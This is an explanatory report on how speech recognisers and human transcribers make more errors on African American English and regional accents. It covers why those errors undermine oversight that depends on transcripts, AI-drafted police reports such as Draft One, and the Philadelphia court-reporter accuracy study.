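# Unequal Error in AI Perception Layers: Dialect, Accent and the Transcripts Behind Human Oversight

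## How speech becomes a record that people judge by

Courts, police forces, clinics and care services use transcripts to establish what a person said, often without playing the recording. In England and Wales, the police must record their interviews with suspects. Lauren Harrington, a linguist at the University of York, writes in *Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews* (2023) that the recording is legally the evidence and the transcript only a copy, but the transcript is often the only version anyone refers to in court. American courts and lawyers regularly rely on private transcription services, and independent checks on the services' accuracy are lacking, according to *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English* (2026).

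A transcript may come from a person, such as the court reporter who makes the official record of a hearing, or from automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns recorded speech into text. Both make more mistakes on some dialects and accents than on others. This is a problem for human oversight, in which people use the records of a system or an institution to check, correct or overrule it.

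In engineering, the perception layer is the part of a system that turns the world into data for later stages to use. The logging layer stores what happened so that people or software can check it later. If the perception layer gets a word wrong, the logging layer stores the wrong word. Cameras and other sensors are perception layers too, but this report examines speech.

### From the spoken sentence to the decision

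Getting from a spoken sentence to a decision about the speaker can take up to seven stages: recording, segmentation, speaker attribution, recognition, automatic correction or summary, human review, and the decision. Not every transcript goes through all of them. A court reporter typing during a hearing separates the voices and recognises the words at the same time.

Recording comes first, and no later stage can restore speech the microphone missed. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), explains that speech is easier to recognise from a head-mounted microphone in a quiet room than from a distant one on a noisy street. Police body cameras often record people standing well away from the microphone.

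Software then cuts the recording into segments. Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, works on 30-second windows. A cut in the wrong place can separate a word from the sentence that would have made it clear. Long silences inside a segment also cause problems. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) inserted silence into test recordings and found that it could cause Whisper to hallucinate, producing text that matches nothing in the audio. The effect was much stronger for some accents than for others.

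Speaker attribution means deciding who said which words. When software does it, engineers call it diarisation. Suppose an officer asks a suspect "So you knew?", gets no answer, and then says "yeah" to a colleague at the door. If the "yeah" is attributed to the suspect, the transcript contains a false admission even though every word in it is correct.

Recognition turns each segment into words, which another program may then edit. *NLE* (2026) describes a recogniser in which a language model, a program trained on text to predict likely wording, revises a first draft made from the sound. Other programs condense the transcript into a summary or a report, and people summarise too. The clerks who transcribe police interviews in England and Wales summarise long stretches of them, with little or no training in transcription. Harrington's 2023 study repeats an example in which three clerks each recorded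 an unanswered question, one as "no response", another as "no audible reply" and the third as "defendant remained silent". The last wording suggests that the suspect chose not to answer, and it uses "defendant" for someone who may never be charged.

Finally, a person may check the transcript before a judge, juror, doctor or supervisor acts on it. The logging layer determines how much the checker can do. If the organisation has kept the audio, the first draft and the edited version, the checker can trace a doubtful word back to the stage where it changed. If it has kept only the final text, the checker has nothing to compare it with.

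### Dialect, accent and African American English

A dialect has its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, while an accent involves only pronunciation. Harrington's *Written evidence (POL0002)* to a House of Lords committee gives the example of an ASR system that transcribed a West Yorkshire speaker's "muddy" as "moody". The difficulty was the speaker's accent, since the word itself is the same across England.

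African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It has its own rules, but is often mistaken for standard English spoken badly. In AAE, a stressed "been" places an event well in the past, and "done", as in "done left they job", marks an event as completed. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) counted five AAE features in one thirteen-word remark from North Carolina: "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." Three were features of sound, such as the dropped final consonant in "at", and two were features of grammar, the completive "done" and the missing plural in "name".

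Speakers differ in how much of the dialect they use. By the same count, recordings from Princeville, North Carolina, had about 0.19 AAE features per word, against 0.09 in Washington, DC, and 0.05 in Rochester, New York. A speaker's race is therefore only a rough guide to the speech a transcriber will have to handle.

Some sources use the terms Black English or African American Vernacular English (AAVE). In *What's in a name?*, a post on the Language Jones site, the linguist Taylor Jones gives a reason for dropping "vernacular". The word suggests casual talk, but the variety also has a formal register. Jones's example is Martin Luther King Jr. giving a speech.

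### How software and stenographers settle on words

Speech sounds are often ambiguous, and both software and people resolve the ambiguity with expectations about what a speaker is likely to say.

A typical recogniser has two components. The acoustic model estimates how well the sound fits each possible string of words. The language model estimates how likely each string is in ordinary use. After the words "the dog jumped over the", to take an example from Koenecke and colleagues, a language model might give "fence" a 5% chance of coming next. One common way to combine the two, leaving out a correction for length, is to choose the words with the highest value of

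score = log P(words given the sound) + λ × log P(words)

where P stands for probability and λ is a weight that engineers tune. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a small example with invented numbers is easy to follow. A speaker says "gum in the car". The sound gives "gum" a probability of 0.6 and "gun" 0.4. But "gun in the car" is three times as common in the text that trained the language model. With λ set to 1, "gum" scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and "gun" scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The recogniser outputs "gun", even though the sound favoured "gum".

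These expectations usually help software get through noise and rare names, so recent designs rely on them heavily. Ginjala and colleagues distinguish three generations of recogniser. The oldest of the systems they tested maps sound to letters with no language model. Whisper learned one implicitly from 680,000 hours of speech paired with transcripts. The newest systems pass the encoded sound to a large language model that has already learned from text alone. But when the sound is weak or unfamiliar, these expectations can lead the software to produce fluent text that is wrong. When a speaker with an Indian accent read out "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", the largest Whisper model produced "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

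Language models can also assign low probability to dialect grammar. Perplexity is roughly the number of continuations that a model treats as reasonable, and a higher figure means that the wording is less probable. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Koenecke and colleagues measured a perplexity of 305 for the AAE sentence "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". But most of the racial gap in the five commercial recognisers they tested seemed to come from how the acoustic models handled pronunciation and rhythm. They did not find that grammar explained the gap.

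Human listeners work in a comparable way. They combine the sounds they hear ("bottom-up" information) with what they know of the context ("top-down" information), and Harrington adds that they rely more on context when the sounds are hard to make out. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are Philly court reporters accurate with black dialect?* (2019) reports that a court reporter under test in Philadelphia heard "That cop partner been got transferred" and typed "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred". The most likely explanation is that the stressed "been" did not fit any grammar the reporter knew, while a man's name did. The error added a person called Ben to the record and removed the information that the transfer happened long ago. The test came from *Testifying While Black* (2019), a study by Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, who attribute such errors to a mixture of AAE grammar, AAE sound patterns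 and the local accents of a segregated city.

### What word error rate counts

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is word error rate (WER). To compute it, evaluators need a reference transcript, a carefully made human transcript against which they score the other one. (The reference can itself be wrong, since people make it.) They line up the two texts and find the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other:

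WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference transcript. WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

| Reference transcript | Other transcript | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gum in the car | Gun in the car | 1 substitution in 4 words | 0.25 |
| I could not see | I couldn't see | 1 substitution and 1 deletion in 4 words | 0.50 |
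| That cop partner been got transferred | That cop partner, Ben, got transferred | 1 substitution in 6 words | 0.17 |

Word error rate (WER) gives every word the same weight, so it penalises harmless rewording as heavily as a change of meaning. Transcribing "gum" as "gun" could change a criminal case, yet writing "couldn't" for "could not", which does not change the meaning, scores twice as badly. The invented "Ben" scores best of all. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) treats this weakness of WER as well established and notes that a better WER does not always bring better results in the tasks that use the transcripts.

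Evaluators can repair part of this by normalising both texts before scoring them. Jurafsky and Martin list expanding contractions among the standard steps, and with that step "couldn't" would not count as an error. Normalising does not help with "gun", and it can remove things that matter. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) gives punctuation as an example. Normalising can also remove meaningful small sounds. Koenecke and colleagues deleted "mhm", "uh" and similar fillers before scoring because the commercial systems treated them inconsistently. That is reasonable when comparing recognisers, but in a clinic "mm-hm" may be a patient's yes and "uh-uh" a no. A review of medical uses, *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, cites tests in which Google and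 Amazon systems got such sounds wrong more than 90% of the time.

WER also doesn't show who spoke or how many errors change the meaning. To count the errors that do, researchers usually have to read them one at a time. Two groups can therefore have similar WERs even if one group's errors are more serious. Harrington's 2023 study compared three commercial recognisers on Standard Southern British English and West Yorkshire English. Accent did not significantly predict WER, but the transcripts of West Yorkshire speakers contained more errors that could do damage in a police interview.

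### Why unequal error is worse for oversight

Differential error is error whose rate depends on the group a person belongs to. Koenecke and colleagues ran recordings through five commercial systems and found an average word error rate (WER) of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. These averages understate the difference in usable transcripts, because 23% of the Black speakers' excerpts had a WER above 0.5, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

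Suppose an inspector compares 1,000 police interviews from each of two groups, and 100 interviews in each group really contain a threat. If transcription errors add a false threat to 2% of the other 900 interviews in each group, the inspector counts 118 interviews with threats per group. Both totals are too high, and 18 people in each group have a false threat on record, but the inspector correctly finds no difference between the groups. If the false rate is 6% for one group and still 2% for the other, the first group's total rises to 154. The inspector then finds nearly a third more interviews with threats in that group, although the real numbers are equal.

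Adding more records does not shrink the relative gap. With 100,000 interviews per group, the totals would be about 15,400 and 11,800, and the difference would be more statistically significant.

A little algebra shows the general case. Let p be the true share of interviews with some feature, m the chance that transcription misses the feature when it is there, and f the chance that transcription adds it when it is not. The recorded share is then

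p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − m − f)

If m and f are the same for two groups, subtracting one group's measured share from the other's cancels the added f and leaves the true gap multiplied by (1 − m − f). With both error rates at 5%, a real gap of ten percentage points appears as nine. Equal error at ordinary rates shrinks a real difference but, on average, does not create one. If m or f differs between the groups, the errors can create a gap where none exists.

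Unequal error can also hide a real difference. Suppose 12% of one group and 10% of another complain of rough treatment during their interviews, and transcription loses 25% of the first group's complaints and 10% of the second's. The recorded rate is 9% for both, so an inspector who relies on the transcripts sees equal treatment.

A system can have a small gap between groups and still make many errors, so the gap alone is not enough to judge it by. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues, the recogniser with no language model had the smallest ratio of error rates between its worst-served and best-served ethnic groups, 1.58, but it got 41.6% of words wrong for Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a recent system, got only 8.45% wrong for Black speakers, but that was three times its rate for white speakers. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both the error rate for each group and the relative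 gap. An inspector needs the relative gap to compare groups, while someone whose own case depends on a transcript has more reason to care about the error rate.

### Errors that a reader cannot see

A reader who sees "Touch wood with we alright" in a transcript knows that something has gone wrong and can ask for the audio. Other errors are not visible in the text. In another of Harrington's examples, a speaker breaks off mid-word: "He does a cooki- he does cooking now." The software produced "He does a cookie. He is cooking now." Both sentences are grammatical and close to the sounds, but the speaker was not talking about a cookie. Harrington expects errors of this kind to be the hardest to spot.

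A reader without the recording can test a transcript only by asking whether it makes sense. The recogniser's language model has already favoured word sequences that make sense, as has the stenographer's knowledge of English, so an error that got through for that reason will usually make sense to the reader too. Knowledge of the case may even make the error more convincing. Police officers working on one poor-quality recording believed that the speakers were discussing the weights of drugs. An independent expert transcribed it and found that they were talking about how much they could lift in the gym. A prosecutor could not have told from the police version alone that the subject was wrong, and the rest of the case file would have made that version look likelier.

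## Four views on what to do about unequal transcription error

Few people who work with transcripts dispute that they contain hidden errors, or that the errors are more common for some speakers than for others. The disagreement is about where to intervene. Speech researchers want to train recognisers on more kinds of speech. Many police departments rely on officers to check the software's drafts. Forensic linguists want courts to listen to the recording, and civil liberties groups want to stop some uses of the software altogether. Some people hold more than one of these views.

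### Better recognisers

A recogniser learns which sounds go with which words from recordings paired with transcripts. If few of the recordings come from AAE speakers, it has few examples of pronunciations such as "test" without the final "t". Koenecke and colleagues therefore recommended that developers train on more varied speech, including AAE. If a shortage of examples causes the errors, adding more should remove many of them.

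Howard University, a historically Black university, is collecting such examples with funding from Google. Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* describes the partnership, Project Elevate Black Voices, which Howard professor Gloria Washington and Google researcher Courtney Heldreth came up with. Lucretia Williams, who leads the work at Howard, and her team recruited more than 530 African Americans in 32 states. Participants received up to $599 to answer questions such as "What are your hobbies?" over three weeks. A Black-owned company transcribed the resulting 600 hours of speech. The choice of transcriber matters because software trained on transcripts that turn "been" into "Ben" would learn the same mistake.

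Williams argues that Black Americans should not have to switch to standard English to use devices they have paid for. Howard has kept ownership of the recordings to prevent uses that would harm the participants or their privacy. For now, only Google and historically Black colleges and universities can use them, and the colleges must apply with a specific project. This restriction also keeps the recordings from most of the companies that sell transcription to police forces. The recorded answers about hobbies are also probably calmer and clearer than much of the speech that body cameras pick up.

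Other engineers hope to correct errors after recognition by having a language model revise the recogniser's draft. If the draft has "gun in the car" and the speaker goes on to mention spearmint, the model could use that context to change "gun" to "gum". This needs no new recordings, and a company can add it to a recogniser it already sells. But a model that assigns a low probability to "he a pastor" may also "correct" the speaker's grammar, or replace an obvious error with one that reads well.

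Fixing the recogniser would prevent errors without relying on someone to catch them, so it would help people whose transcripts nobody will ever check. A defendant with a diligent lawyer may get someone to replay the audio, but a caller to a benefits office probably will not.

### Human review of a machine draft

Police departments that use report-writing software depend on human review. The best-known program, Draft One, comes from Axon, which also makes body cameras. An officer picks a recording, the program transcribes the audio, and a large language model turns the transcript into a first-person account with bracketed gaps for missing details. The officer fills the gaps, edits the text and signs to confirm that it is accurate. Axon's list of safeguards, published in Police Magazine, includes another round of human review after the officer signs.

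Stephen Redfearn, the police chief in Boulder, Colorado, told the COPS Office (2025), the US Justice Department's community policing office, that the program had substantially cut the time officers spent writing reports and improved their quality. A supervisor in Boulder also looks over each report, and the department planned monthly audits to compare reports with the footage. Other users told the COPS Office that the software captures speech the officer did not notice or has forgotten. Jason Lucas, a detective in Oklahoma City, said the software could not invent evidence because everything in the report came from something the camera had recorded.

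An officer is better placed than most reviewers to catch errors because the officer was there. If the draft has "gun in the car", the officer who searched the car knows it contained only chewing gum. Because that knowledge comes from outside the transcript, it can expose an error that looks plausible on the page. If the officer's account differs from the transcript, someone can play the footage.

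Departments differ in how far they trust this arrangement. Fortune (2024) reported that Oklahoma City used Draft One only for minor incidents that did not lead to an arrest, while Lafayette, Indiana, allowed it in any kind of case. Fort Collins, Colorado, allowed it for every type of report, but officers found that it worked badly near noisy downtown bars. Boulder began with minor incidents and extended the program to all cases, including a sexual assault case, after district attorneys praised the reports. In *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, the television reporter Ross Jones (2026) wrote that a small but growing number of Michigan departments use such tools. The Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution.

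In Wheat Ridge, Colorado, the software puts deliberate errors into the drafts, and officers must correct them before submitting a report, according to CBS News. This is a reasonable test of whether the officer has read the draft, but a weaker test of whether the officer would notice a wrong word that fits the story. Retired police chief Robert Dowd (2026) argues in *Your officers are already using AI for reports* that supervisors must also change how they work, by verifying AI-drafted reports and taking responsibility for them.

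Redfearn offered less evidence on accents. When the COPS Office asked about heavily accented English, he described a video from Axon in which the software correctly transcribed an officer with a strong southern accent. One clip chosen by the seller is poor evidence about members of the public, who usually stand further from the microphone than the officer does. Redfearn conceded that the software could have trouble with people who do not speak English. A captain in Oklahoma City described a report of an exchange between a victim and a person who spoke no English. The report included the victim's words but none of the other person's.

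Researchers who recommend review have begun to identify what reviewers should check. Eric Piza and Savannah Reid of Northeastern University tested software on dialogue from body cameras. According to Northeastern Global News' *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (2026), the software got most of the text right but had trouble tracking who was speaking when people took turns. Piza and Reid concluded that human review remains essential before anyone uses such transcripts to build a criminal case or discipline an officer. The article also describes a draft report from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog, because the software had treated dialogue from *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing at the scene, as part of the encounter. The camera had recorded those words, so Lucas's reassurance does not rule out this kind of error.

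Detectives at the Metropolitan Police in London have tried a similar division of labour in informal trials. Detective Inspector Richard Kempshall described them to the House of Lords Public Services Committee in *Police transcription* (2025), an uncorrected record of oral evidence. A typist needs up to a day to transcribe 30 minutes of interview. The software was much faster but made more errors, and it sometimes added a third person who had not been in the conversation. Kempshall saw potential in the software, provided a person reviews its output.

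### The recording as primary evidence

Juries in England and Wales often hear a prosecutor and a police officer read aloud extracts from the transcript of a police interview. Kate Haworth, a linguist and former barrister, wants courts to play the recording instead. Haworth compared speech with a crime scene at an earlier hearing in the Public Services Committee's *Police transcription* (2025). Police no longer walk through a crime scene touching things, and Haworth argues that they should also disturb spoken evidence as little as possible. Transcribing, summarising or acting out an interview changes it. Haworth considers it a mistake to ask how often these changes do serious harm, since courts can avoid the risk by playing the recording.

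Playing the recording restores tone and hesitation, but a juror who does not know AAE may still hear "Ben" instead of "been". Helen Fraser, who directs a research hub on language in forensic evidence at the University of Melbourne, therefore wants courts to play the audio with a reliable transcript. She compares the transcript to television subtitles, which help viewers hear what the actors say if the subtitles are right.

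When a transcript is wrong, people who read it tend to hear its wrong words in the recording, an effect called priming. Harrington, in *The use of transcripts in the criminal courts*, points out that priming leaves juries with an impossible task. The court gives them a transcript because the recording is hard to understand, then expects them to use the recording to judge whether the transcript is right. Judges are susceptible too. Fraser, in *How 'Enhanced' Forensic Audio Is Evaluated in Criminal Trials*, warns that "enhanced" audio may only make a misleading transcript more believable.

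Forensic linguists therefore want transcripts checked under a tested procedure before the jury sees them. Experts who transcribe difficult recordings start with no information about the case and receive the relevant parts only after several drafts. Two or more people usually take part. Harrington proposes that police transcribers work in a similar way, independently of the investigation, and that they know the speaker's dialect and be tested regularly. In the case of the recording that police took for a conversation about drugs, a transcriber who did not know what they suspected would have had less reason to hear it that way.

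Fraser and Harrington disagree somewhat about software. Fraser uses automatic transcripts every day for convenience but would not recommend them for police evidence in the foreseeable future. Fraser argues that people can count a recogniser's mistakes in a test because they know what the speaker said, but with a real covert recording they often have nothing to check the transcript against. Harrington also rules out software for indistinct audio, but would accept it for first drafts of clear police interviews within a managed process. However, the York group's own experiment found that people correcting such drafts leave many errors in place.

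*Speech Recognition in Policing*, a March 2026 policy brief by Harrington, James Tompkinson and eight colleagues at the University of York, sets out conditions for using the technology. The group includes speech scientists and safety researchers. The brief calls for rigorous testing, human oversight and safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under this approach, a police force would have to show that its whole procedure works for the people it interviews, and a supplier's overall accuracy figure would not be enough.

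One objection to relying on recordings is that listening takes time. Haworth accepts that people need something to skim, and recalls getting a case file 30 minutes before a trial, with a 15-minute walk to court and a 45-minute interview to listen to. Kempshall suggests editing the recordings, and has seen a four-hour interview cut to about ten minutes of key clips, which the court can play alongside a full transcript. At the same hearing, Superintendent Mark Kenny of Greater Manchester Police said that people under arrest are in distress, and that some come across far worse on a recording than on paper. A written transcript might also give some protection to a defendant whose accent a juror dislikes.

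### Refusing or halting some uses

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposes AI-written police reports outright. Its policy analyst Jay Stanley (2024) makes the case in a white paper, *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*. He thinks better speech recognition would solve only some of the problems, so he opposes the practice even if the software is proved fair.

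Dialect is one of those problems. If the recogniser gets an AAE speaker's word wrong, the language model can build the whole account around it, and nothing in the finished prose shows that the word was in doubt. Stanley expects many such errors to survive the officer's review. He links to a case in which a suspect told police "give me a lawyer dog" and a court found that he had not asked for a lawyer. Axon can plant an absurd sentence in a draft, such as one about a flying squirrel, to check that officers are reading, but its chief executive admitted that most agencies had declined to use the feature.

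Stanley's argument about memory would hold even if the recogniser made no errors. An officer's recollection and the camera footage are separate pieces of evidence. If software writes the report from the footage and the officer then reads it, the text may overwrite what the officer remembers, leaving the court with only the footage and a summary of it. This also counts against the police's own argument, because an officer can catch the software's errors only by remembering the event independently, and reading the draft may damage that memory. The software may also pick up something the officer never heard. Departments count this as a benefit, but Stanley warns that the officer could use it afterwards to justify an unlawful search.

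Stanley also objects to the secrecy. American prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that favours the accused, and an early draft that differs from the final report might qualify. An Axon executive said the company deliberately does not store the original draft, to spare its customers "disclosure headaches". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, concluded in July 2025 that neither a police chief nor an independent researcher could meaningfully audit how officers use Draft One.

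In a later post, the ACLU describes a study in which 92 senior officers rated 80 police reports without knowing that Draft One had produced 20 of them. The officers could not tell which reports involved AI, but they rated those reports as significantly less accurate. The ratings show how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers, not whether they matched the footage. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, adds that companies selling report-writing software also sell police equipment such as Tasers and licence-plate readers, and could tune the software to present their own products favourably, but doubts that any company does this yet.

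As an alternative, Stanley suggests that officers record a spoken account of the incident and have software transcribe it, with the audio kept on file. This would solve the memory problem if officers spoke before watching the footage. The software would also be transcribing only one person, speaking into a nearby microphone. But the report would then depend on what the officer heard and remembered of an AAE speaker's words, and the officer may understand the dialect no better than the software does.

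Some authorities have stopped short of the ACLU's position and refused the software only for now. EFF quotes a memo from the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which does not accept police narratives written with AI but hopes to rely on them in the near future. Greater Manchester Police looked at automatic transcripts of suspect interviews and decided against them. Kenny gave the high error rate as the reason and named the area's varied regional accents as one cause of the errors. Better software could change both decisions, but it would not change the ACLU's position.

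### The human records that machines would replace

All four positions must account for the faults in existing records. Kempshall told the Lords that both human and machine transcripts will contain errors, and that later reviewers often compound them, because once one person has heard a phrase a certain way, everyone who reads the transcript hears it that way too. Haworth described a police typist who left out every question mark because an officer had once told her to, and whose newer colleagues copied her. Other typists in the same force were horrified. In another case, typists sent officers their transcripts with a note saying "Please check", but the officers thought the typists were responsible for the documents and made no changes. In the Lords' own uncorrected record, a member asks about "forensic audit" in a discussion of forensic audio, which may be a slip of the tongue or a typist's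 error.

If a police force turns down speech recognition software, speakers still get a typist's transcript, which may be less accurate. A sensible comparison would therefore test the software against the current typists on the same recordings, separately for each group of speakers, because an overall average could mislead. In an invented example, typists get 20% of one group's words wrong and 10% of another's, while software gets 12% and 3% wrong. The software improves both groups' transcripts, but the first group's error rate goes from twice the second's to four times, which could leave an inspector comparing the two groups worse off.

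Even a careful comparison of error rates omits some considerations. Tompkinson notes that a human transcriber can explain in court how they arrived at a wording, and asks who would answer for a machine's wording. A fault in a popular recogniser also affects every force that buys it, whereas a typist's habits affect one office. However, a repeated fault is easier to find and fix. Draft One replaces an officer's own report rather than a transcript. To find out whether it treats AAE speakers worse than officers' own reports do, researchers would have to know how well officers understand and remember what those speakers tell them, which word error rate (WER) cannot measure.

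### Questions for the evidence

Some of this disagreement is about principle. Better speech recognition would not answer Stanley's objection about memory, and Haworth would want courts to play the recording even if most transcripts were good. Much of the rest depends on facts researchers can measure.

If court reporters and police typists record every dialect equally well, the case for replacing them with software weakens, but if they do badly on AAE, opponents of software must account for the errors human transcribers make. Falling machine error rates would support the people who want to fix the recogniser, but only if the worst-served speakers share in the improvement. Police departments need to know whether reviewers catch the errors that change meaning, as well as the ones that look odd on the page. Everyone needs to know whether errors change decisions, since a mistake that never affects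 a judgment matters less than one that makes a suspect sound guilty. It also matters whether audits can find the errors and the stage at which they enter, because otherwise a force cannot tell whether a new recogniser, a second reviewer or a return to the recording would solve its problem.

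## How accurately human transcribers record dialect speech

Much of what researchers know about human transcribers and dialect comes from the Philadelphia test in which a court reporter typed "Ben" for "been". Court reporters there need 95% accuracy to qualify, but in the test they got only 82.9% of the words right on recordings of African American English (AAE). A later comparison of private transcription services also found more mistakes on AAE than on standard English. Research on police typists in England and Wales has focused on the choices they make, so it provides less evidence of how well they hear different accents.

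### Rachel Jeantel's testimony

The idea for the Philadelphia test came from a 2013 murder trial in Florida. George Zimmerman, a neighbourhood watch volunteer, had shot and killed Trayvon Martin, a Black seventeen-year-old. Martin's friend Rachel Jeantel, who had been on the phone with him until moments before he died, testified for nearly six hours. Her account contradicted Zimmerman's on whether Martin had been running away. The jury acquitted Zimmerman.

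One juror later said that Jeantel was hard to understand and not credible. Another said that nobody mentioned her in more than 16 hours of deliberation (Rickford and King, 2016, *Language and Linguistics on Trial*). The jurors had no transcript of her testimony and did not ask to have parts of it read back, though they could have. When one juror interrupted to check whether Jeantel had said "again" or "still", the judge replied that jurors could not ask questions.

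Rickford and King, both linguists, analysed nearly 15 hours of Jeantel's recorded speech and found that it followed the regular grammar of AAE, with some possible Caribbean influence, though many people online had mocked her for having no grammar. She left out the possessive "-s" in 107 of 113 places, as in "his daddy fiancée house", but left out the plural "-s" only 27% of the time. Other AAE speakers also drop the plural ending much less often than the possessive. She often omitted "is" in the middle of a clause but kept it at the end, where AAE requires it. A transcriber who knows these rules can use them to check words they didn't hear clearly, as any transcriber does with standard English.

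Dialect was one of several obstacles to understanding Jeantel. The courtroom was unusually large and had poor acoustics. In the short samples that a phonetician measured, she spoke about as loudly as the prosecutor, but her voice was low-pitched, which would have made her harder to follow. Rickford and King also think that prejudice against her dialect and race strongly affected how jurors heard her. The trial therefore cannot show how much difficulty the dialect caused by itself.

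Jeantel also had to deny in court that she had said something attributed to her in the transcript of her pretrial deposition. Taylor Jones listened to the tape and concluded that the transcript was wrong, as Rickford and King had separately. Jones and colleagues say that watching her defend herself prompted their study.

Rickford and King found similar errors elsewhere. In a 2015 police transcript of a call from a California jail, "I'm fitna be admitted" ("I'm about to be admitted") became "I'm fit to be admitted". In Britain, a Jamaican Creole speaker told police "mi drap a groun" ("I fell to the ground"), and the transcript had "I drop the gun". A Creole-speaking interpreter checked the recording and caught the mistake. Cases like these show how serious an error can be, but not how often errors happen. To measure that, Jones and colleagues needed recordings whose correct wording they already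 knew.

### The test in Philadelphia

Jones and colleagues recruited 27 working court reporters, a third of the official pool in Philadelphia. Nine native speakers of African American English (AAE), from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City, recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. The researchers chose the sentences to cover 13 grammatical features of the dialect, alone and in combination.

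For each sentence, reporters heard a warning tone, the sentence twice, and then ten seconds of silence. The order of sentences and voices was random. Reporters had to type what they heard, as they do at work, and then put it into "classroom English", which is not part of their job. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019) gives a total of 2,241 transcriptions, from 27 reporters and 83 sentences.

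| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Words transcribed correctly | 82.9% |
| Whole sentences transcribed correctly | 59.5% |
| Sentences paraphrased correctly | 33% |
| Transcriptions whose errors changed who, what, when or where | 31% |
| Transcriptions that were gibberish | 11% |

None of the 27 reporters reached 95% by any measure. The word score is the fairest one to compare with the certificate, because stenography exams count errors word by word. By that score, the reporters got 17 words in every hundred wrong, more than three times what the certificate allows. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Student Fellow Project* compares the 95% standard with the 40.5% of sentences that contained a mistake, which makes the shortfall look bigger than it was. A reporter who gets 95% of words right, with the errors scattered at random, would get only about 74% of six-word sentences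 completely right (0.95⁶).

All the errors fell in 40.5% of the sentences. If those sentences were about as long as the rest, the reporters got roughly 42% of the words in them wrong (17.1 divided by 40.5). About three-quarters of the flawed transcriptions changed the sentence's content.

The reporters' paraphrases were even worse than their transcriptions. *Language on Trial* (King and Rickford, 2023) gives the same two accuracy figures, 59.5% for transcription and 33% for paraphrase. Some reporters typed every word correctly but misunderstood the sentence, while a few understood it but typed it wrongly. A reporter can record a sentence without understanding it, but the reader of the transcript needs to know what it means. L. Alexander Walker, who wrote the Harvard piece as a student fellow, saw an interviewer take a client's "she be drunk" to mean that the woman was drunk right then. In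 AAE it means that she is often drunk, and an accurate transcript would not have corrected the interviewer's mistake.

### What the reporters misheard

One of the sentences was "He don't be in that neighborhood." In AAE, "be" in this position marks a habit, so the sentence means that he isn't usually there. A court reporter typed "We going to be in this neighborhood." That is four errors against six reference words, a word error rate (WER) of 0.67. The errors changed "he" to "we" and "that" to "this", and turned a denial into a prediction, so the record would have lost any alibi the sentence supported.

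Sound and grammar probably both contributed to the error. Jones and colleagues note that AAE speakers can shorten "don't" to something like "ohn". Without its first consonant, "don't be" sounds close to "gonna be", and a listener who does not know the habitual "be" has a reason to prefer the future tense because standard English allows it. The reporter paraphrased the sentence as "We are going to be in this neighborhood", so the reporter sincerely believed the speaker had said "gonna be".

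A smaller trial run shows the same interaction. Rickford and King report that one listener heard "did his wife friend come" as "did his white friend call". Standard English requires "wife's friend", so a listener who expects the "'s" and does not hear it may look for another word that fits before "friend", such as "white". Another listener heard "was there" as "is dead".

Some of the Philadelphia transcriptions made no sense. "Mark sister friend been got married" became "Wallets is the friend big", and "He don't eat meat" became "He's bindling me". One reporter typed "He a delivery man" as "he's Larry, man" and paraphrased it as "He's a leery man". The missing "is" seems to have led the reporter to split "delivery" and hear a name in it, much as the stressed "been" was misheard as the name Ben.

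Some reporters made a different kind of error because they were reluctant to type an offensive word. In AAE, a speaker can use a form of the n-word with "a" in front of it to mean "I". These reporters replaced or left out the word without realising that it referred to the speaker. One typed "He got home" for a sentence that meant "I got home a long time ago", which changed who got home and omitted when.

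Words that mark the timing of an action seem to cause particular trouble. In the trial run, ten people who did not speak AAE, most of them white, correctly understood the habitual "be" and the stressed "been" only 10% of the time. In 1975, Rickford had tested the stressed "been" by asking 25 Black and 25 white people four questions about sentences such as "She been married", which implies that she still is. Fifteen Black participants and one white participant answered all four correctly, while ten white participants got all four wrong.

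### Black court reporters and attitudes to the dialect

Black court reporters did not transcribe the sentences significantly more accurately than white ones. Gender, education and years on the job made no significant difference either. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that about 26% of the sample, or seven people, was Black, so the test could have detected only a large difference.

The newspaper reported that Black reporters made fewer mistakes with syntax and paraphrased better, but Jones and colleagues describe weak evidence that Black reporters handled the accents better and still struggled with the grammar. Seven people are too few to show which account is right.

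A transcriber's race is a poor guide to whether they know the dialect. In the trial run, all six AAE speakers transcribed and paraphrased all 32 sentences correctly. The people who did not speak AAE got both tasks right only 45% of the time. The researchers also tested seven lawyers, three of whom spoke AAE, and the Black lawyers did much better than the others. Jones suggested that Black court reporters may move in different social circles from the people they record, or may avoid stigmatized forms. Several made a point of saying that they "don't speak like that". Hiring more Black court reporters would therefore not solve the problem unless some of them knew the dialect well.

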